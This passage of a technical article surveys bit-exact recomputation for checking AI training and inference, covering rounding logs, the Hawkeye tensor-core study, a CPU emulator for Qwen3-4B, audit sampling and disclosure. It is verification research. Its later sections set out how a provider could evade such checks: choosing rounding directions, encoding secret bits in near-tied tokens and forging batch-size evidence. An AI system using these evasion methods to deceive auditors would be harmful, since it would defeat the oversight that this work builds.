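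Rounding to FP32 leaves a mismatch when the trainer's and auditor's results lie on opposite sides of a midpoint between two adjacent FP32 numbers. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded. Suppose they were rounding to whole numbers. The trainer computes 2.4999, rounds down to 2 and logs "down". The auditor computes 2.5001, which would round up to 3, but it follows the log and also gets 2.

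The auditor must not copy every direction, though. If the trainer computes 2.0001 and the auditor 1.9999, both should round to 2, but copying "down" would make the auditor round to 1. The trainer logs a direction only when its value is farther than a threshold from the number it rounds to, and otherwise logs "ignore".

Srivastava's team trained the image classifier ResNet-50 and fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 on three types of NVIDIA GPU. Every pair of GPUs ended with identical weights when rounding used the log, but the weights still drifted apart when rounding was done without it.

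| Per training step | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log with one byte per rounding | 456 MB | 92 MB |
| Log after packing and compression | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Roundings the auditor had to correct | about 25 | about 21 |
| Time without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Trainer's time | 28 s | 11 s |
| Auditor's time | 31 s | 13.5 s |

Storage is the main drawback. The ResNet-50 run makes 100 passes through 50,000 images in batches of 64, or about 78,000 steps. Its log would be about 7.5 TB, which is a lot for a model with 23 million parameters. Only about 25 of the 456 million entries per step change anything, but the trainer can't tell which ones because it doesn't know the auditor's values. The times also seem to leave out the extra time needed for FP64 arithmetic, which many GPUs do much more slowly than FP32.

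If the final weights differ, the two sides find the disputed step by binary search. Each side hashed its weights at regular intervals and stored the hashes in a Merkle tree. With a hash every five steps, the ResNet-50 run has about 15,600 hashes, so 14 comparisons are enough to find the first one that differs. A judge then has to repeat only the steps just before that hash.

A dishonest trainer who knows the auditor's GPU could choose the rounding direction wherever the auditor's value is close to a midpoint. Srivastava and colleagues consider this a minor risk, because the trainer still has to use the agreed data and settings. The weights of models trained on different GPUs were also only 1.1 apart, compared with 133 for models that saw the data in a different order. But 25 such choices per step add up to about two million over the run, and nobody has shown what an attacker could do with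 them.

### Hawkeye

The auditor needs a log because it can't predict how the trainer's GPU rounds. Hawkeye, a system by Badash and colleagues, infers a tensor core's rounding rules by running specially chosen 16 × 16 matrices through a single tensor-core instruction. A CPU can then follow those rules to repeat the tensor core's matrix multiplications exactly.

One test finds the order of addition. For each output element, the instruction adds 16 products to an accumulator. Hawkeye picks a subset of these 17 numbers, sets its members to values of about a million that cancel out, and sets the rest to about a millionth. It then runs the instruction again with zeros in place of the large values. If the two results match in every bit, the chip must have added up the subset before adding any other number, because otherwise the large values would have erased some of the small ones. On Ampere, the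 A100's architecture, the only such subset with more than one member was the accumulator and the first eight products, so the chip adds these nine numbers first and the other eight products afterwards.

To find the internal precision, Hawkeye computes 1 − 1 + 2⁻ᶜ for larger and larger c. On Ampere, the result is 2⁻²⁴ when c is 24 and 0 when c is 25, so the chip keeps 24 fraction bits. Another test replaces the small term with 0.75 × 2⁻²⁴. Rounding to the nearest value would give 2⁻²⁴, but the chip returns 0, so it cuts off the extra bits. Further tests cover very small numbers, the final conversion to FP32, and BF16 sums that temporarily exceed the largest FP32 number. The results agree with the rules that Khattak and Mikaitis found for the same chips.

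These rules don't explain the example that opens the Hawkeye paper, in which an A100 returned 0.0020 for 65504 + 0.001 − 65504 + 0.001 and an L40S returned 0. Both teams found that the two chips add FP16 products the same way. The largest product has an exponent of 15, so the last bit the chip keeps is worth 2¹⁵⁻²⁴ = 2⁻⁹, or about 0.00195. Both small products are below that, so both chips should return 0. The A100 probably ran a different kernel, for example one that adds the first and third products in one thread and the second and fourth in another. The example does show that results can differ without any cheating, but the software is a more likely cause than the chip.

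In the main test, Hawkeye reproduced all 100,000 random 16 × 16 products bit for bit. Badash and colleagues also report that every product of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices matched. Multiplying two matrices of this size took 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro CPU, depending on the number format and the GPU it imitated. That is about 2.7 billion operations per second in FP16. At this speed, replaying 1,000 tokens through a model with 8 billion parameters would take more than an hour and a half.

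Badash and colleagues write that a verifier only needs to know which GPU the provider used, which is true for their test kernels, where the instruction is applied in a known order. A provider that uses cuBLAS may be running a split-K kernel, and the verifier then also has to know where that kernel splits the sum. Badash and colleagues leave attention and complete models to future work.

### Cankaya's emulator

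Cankaya has built an emulator for a complete model. It runs on a CPU and predicts the activations of Qwen3-4B on an A100, L40, L40S or H100. The tensor-core rules come from earlier studies, but a model rounds numbers in many other places, and the emulator has to imitate them all:

- For the GPU's approximate exponential, Cankaya ran the instruction on every possible 32-bit input and stored the results in a 4 GB table.
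- In matrix multiplications, the emulator follows the kernel's order along K, because the size of the running total determines which bits the next step cuts off. It rounds to BF16 wherever the GPU writes BF16 values to memory.
- FlashAttention adds new products to a running total from earlier blocks, so the emulator can't start each block from zero. The compiler also fuses a multiplication and an addition in the softmax, which removes one rounding.
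- In RMSNorm, the threads combine their partial sums in an order that changes between PyTorch versions.
- The sines and cosines for position encodings have to come from NVIDIA's math library rather than the CPU's own.

The first version imitated the open-source library CUTLASS. Ordinary PyTorch uses cuBLAS, and Cankaya found no obvious pattern in how cuBLAS picks kernels. But cuBLAS can report which kernel it would use for a given matrix shape and number format. Cankaya queried it for every shape that Qwen3-4B can produce on a given GPU and saved the results in a catalogue. This takes minutes, and a catalogue of several hundred thousand shapes takes up a few megabytes. Cankaya then had to match each kernel in the catalogue to one of four ways of adding up the products.

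With CUTLASS kernels, the emulator made no errors. It reproduced every value in the feed-forward block on all four GPUs, including the FP32 accumulators. In the attention block, it reproduced about 71 million values for a 4,000-token text. It also exactly matched a pass through all 36 layers on an A100, for texts of 32 and 250 tokens. With cuBLAS, the results matched on the A100 and L40S at every length tested. On the H100, they matched at 250 tokens and above, but 37.9% of one multiplication's outputs were wrong at 100 tokens.

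All these tests processed a whole text in one pass, as in prefill. Providers generate answers token by token in batches of changing size, and the emulator's results don't yet cover that.

### What the provider has to record

According to Cankaya, a verifier can reproduce a run on NVIDIA hardware if it involves no atomic additions and the provider has recorded five facts:

1. the exact GPU model
2. the exact weights, in the quantized format that the provider served
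3. how the work was divided among GPUs, separately for prefill and decode
4. the software versions and any custom kernels
5. the batch size at every forward pass

The first four rarely change while a server is running. The batch size changes constantly, but it is only one number per pass, shared by all the requests in the batch. A server that mixes prefill and decode in one pass also has to record each request's phase and length.

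The list covers only what affects the arithmetic of a forward pass. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a much longer list for replaying a result exactly, adding the exact text of the chat template, the driver version, the format of the KV cache, the order of requests, the state of the prefix cache and the state of the random number generator. Patodiya's experiments showed that the prefix cache matters in practice. The paper warns that even its longer list makes known differences visible but does not guarantee a match.

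The same random seed can also produce different random numbers on different GPUs. Srivastava and colleagues gave PyTorch the same seed on five GPU types and got identical random numbers only for lists of up to 40,960 values. Many language models have larger vocabularies and need one random number per vocabulary entry, so a verifier with another type of GPU may have to reproduce the provider's random number generator as well.

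Cankaya suggests hashing one late result, such as the last layer's activations for the last token of a long text, so that the provider doesn't have to store its activations. Those activations depend on nearly everything before them, and a single changed bit gives a completely different hash. Hashes can't be compared with a tolerance, because they don't show whether two values were close. The check can still miss a change so small that rounding removes it before the last layer.

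### How many runs to check

The verifier recomputes k randomly chosen records. If the provider misreported a fraction p of them, the probability of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.1% and k = 3,200, the probability of missing them all is 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 4%, so the verifier catches the provider about 96% of the time.

| Misreported records | 3,200 checked | 32,000 checked |
|---|---|---|
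| 0.1% | 96% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 27% | 96% |
| 0.005% | 15% | 80% |

The required sample size doesn't depend on the total number of records, so a provider with a billion requests needs no larger sample than one with a million. Exact checks also scale better as tampering gets rarer. If tampering becomes ten times rarer, a verifier that averages noisy scores needs a hundred times as many tokens to detect it, while one that uses exact checks needs only ten times as many records. An honest provider with a correct record never fails an exact check.

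The formula assumes independent draws. Cankaya gets 3,200 records by taking 50 batches of 64 requests, but requests from the same batch are not independent if the provider misreports whole batches at a time. The sample then amounts to 50 draws, and the probability of detection falls to about 5%. For a dense model, the content of the other requests in the batch doesn't affect a request's result, so the verifier can instead recompute one request from each of 3,200 batches with about the same amount of computation.

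To estimate the hardware needed, Cankaya assumes a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, with two operations per parameter. An average request on the marketplace OpenRouter has about 6,000 tokens, including the answer. The next table shows how many 192-core server CPUs it would take to finish the work in a day, running at 60% of their peak speed.

| | Small audit | Large audit |
|---|---|---|
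| Requests | 3,200 | 32,000 |
| Tokens per request | 6,000 | 100,000 |
| Operations | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 6.4 × 10²⁰ |
| CPUs for the bare arithmetic | 3 | 460 |
| CPUs if emulation is ten times slower | 30 | 4,600 |

Cankaya's figure of 275 CPUs for the large audit doesn't include the slowdown or the 60%, so the summary "tens to hundreds of CPUs" fits the small audit but not the large one.

The factor of ten is a guess at the minimum, and the real factor could be much higher. At Hawkeye's measured speed, the small audit would take about 16,000 Apple computers a full day. Hawkeye's code is not optimised and a server CPU is much faster, but the gap is so large that the amount of computing needed remains uncertain until somebody times a full audit.

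A verifier with the provider's type of GPU can run the same kernels instead of emulating them. For matrix multiplication, it could also use Yang and colleagues' open equivalents of cuBLAS's kernels, which run at a similar speed. Emulation on a CPU is most useful when the verifier can't get the right GPU or doesn't trust the one it has.

### Rounding errors as evidence

Once a verifier can predict every bit, rounding errors no longer hide tampering, and they help reveal how the provider ran the model. If the recorded setup doesn't reproduce the provider's hash, the verifier can try others, such as a different library version or batch size. A setup that reproduces the hash is probably the real one, or at least one that rounds in the same way.

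Besides customers who suspect a cheaper model, Cankaya considers countries that might agree to limit AI development and then need to check each other's data centres. A country could add secret requests to a batch, or alter its software to free up time for hidden work. If a server reports a batch of 32 but processes 40, the extra eight requests may change the reduction order, and therefore the results of the other 32. An exact replay would show this, but a replay on a different type of GPU would not, because the effect of batch size is no larger than the numerical differences between GPU types.

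Exact replay also closes a channel for smuggling out data. When two tokens are nearly tied, a check with a tolerance has to accept either one, so the provider can encode one bit of a secret in its choice. By the BF16 estimate above, a 1,000-token answer has about six positions where a change of GPU could matter. That is enough for about six secret bits per answer, or about 750 kilobytes across a million answers. Exact replay accepts only one token at each position, so the provider can't hide data this way.

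However, many details of a setup leave no trace in the results, such as pipeline parallelism, the choice between an H100 and an H200, or the batch size during a long prefill. Batch-invariant kernels hide the batch size entirely. Cankaya therefore suggests that an inspector might require kernels that are *not* batch-invariant, so that the batch size affects the results, although a customer who wants repeatable answers would ask for the opposite.

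A determined provider could also forge the evidence, since the emulator shows that a CPU can produce an A100's bits. Imitating another chip would be too slow for most purposes, but imitating another batch size might take very little extra compute. For example, a provider could write a kernel that processes 40 requests but adds up each sum in the order cuBLAS uses for 32. The bits show which arithmetic was done, but they are weaker evidence of which machine did it or what else it was doing.

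### Kernels and chips that remain difficult

The errors on the H100 come from nvjet, a family of closed-source NVIDIA kernels. Cankaya calls this an edge case because cuBLAS picked these kernels only for texts shorter than 250 tokens. But it may be common during decode on Hopper GPUs, because cuBLAS chooses kernels by matrix shape, and decoding for 60 users at once produces a matrix with 60 rows, just as a 60-token prompt does. The problem is probably solvable, as Yang and colleagues have since reconstructed cuBLAS's arithmetic on the H100 without access to its source code.

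Atomic additions are a harder obstacle, because their order can't be recovered from any record of the setup. A provider whose kernels use them has to switch to kernels that don't, such as the Marlin kernel for GPTQ weights.

The emulator doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which include most leading models. Their results can repeat exactly in vLLM, even with contexts of about 120,000 tokens. Cankaya read the Hugging Face code for Qwen3's mixture-of-experts models and found no operation that the emulator lacks. The router uses a matrix multiplication and a softmax, each expert is an ordinary feed-forward block, and the code adds up the experts' outputs in a fixed order. vLLM uses a combined kernel instead, which the emulator would have to model separately. Recording the batch size might not be enough either, since the content of the other requests in the batch could matter.

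For AMD's GPUs, researchers have so far reproduced only the arithmetic units. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* describes software models of three generations, each tested on 10 million sets of random inputs. The oldest, the MI100, is unusually accurate because it adds four FP16 products and the accumulator exactly and rounds only once. An earlier study had reported that it keeps just three extra bits. To emulate a whole AI model, someone would still have to work out how AMD's libraries choose kernels and how its chips approximate exponentials.

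### Training

Training is harder to recompute than inference because the backward pass often uses atomic additions, so the provider usually has to change its kernels. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) fine-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. They used deterministic kernels and, every few steps, saved the full training state, including the optimiser's running averages, the state of the random number generator and the position in the data. With the same type of GPU and the same software, they replayed all 2,100 steps bit for bit. The deterministic kernels made steps 13% to 77% slower, and the slowdown grew with the length of the training texts. Hashing and saving the state added less than 1%.

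Sampling is less effective here because a short training run has few steps, and tampering with a few of them may be enough. If 5 of 200 steps are bad, a random check of 10 steps includes a bad one only 23% of the time. Xia and colleagues look more closely at steps where the reported loss or the size of the update stands out. In a 100-step run where the provider had quadrupled the learning rate in five steps, a 90% chance of finding a bad step took 12 checks instead of 37, and the audit took half as long. When the provider skipped five updates instead, none of them stood out, and the method needed 46 checks and took 38% longer than random sampling. The team calculated these numbers using knowledge of which steps were bad, which a real auditor would not have.

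*Open-1B* (2026) describes the alternative of making a training run reproducible from the start. Its developers trained a language model entirely with RepOps, so anyone can repeat any step on an ordinary CPU, an Apple chip or a consumer NVIDIA GPU. However, matrix multiplications ran several times slower with RepOps than in standard PyTorch.

### What providers would have to disclose

Bit-exact recomputation places little demand on a provider's hardware, but it requires the provider to disclose a lot. The record reveals which chips the provider uses, how it divides a model among them and, through the batch sizes, how busy it is from moment to moment. Disclosing custom kernels could give away some of its most valuable trade secrets. A government could make disclosure a condition of a treaty, but a company selling access to an open-weight model has less reason to agree, especially if its competitors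 don't.

Yang and colleagues have developed two tools that could reduce how much a provider has to reveal. One is a standard format for describing only the details of a matrix-multiplication kernel that affect its output bits. The other is a program that compares the compiled code of two kernels and checks whether they always return the same bits. It may miss some equivalent pairs, but it is designed never to report two kernels as equivalent when their outputs can differ. A trusted auditor could use it to confirm that a public kernel always returns the same bits as the provider's secret one, and verifiers could then replay the computation with the public kernel.
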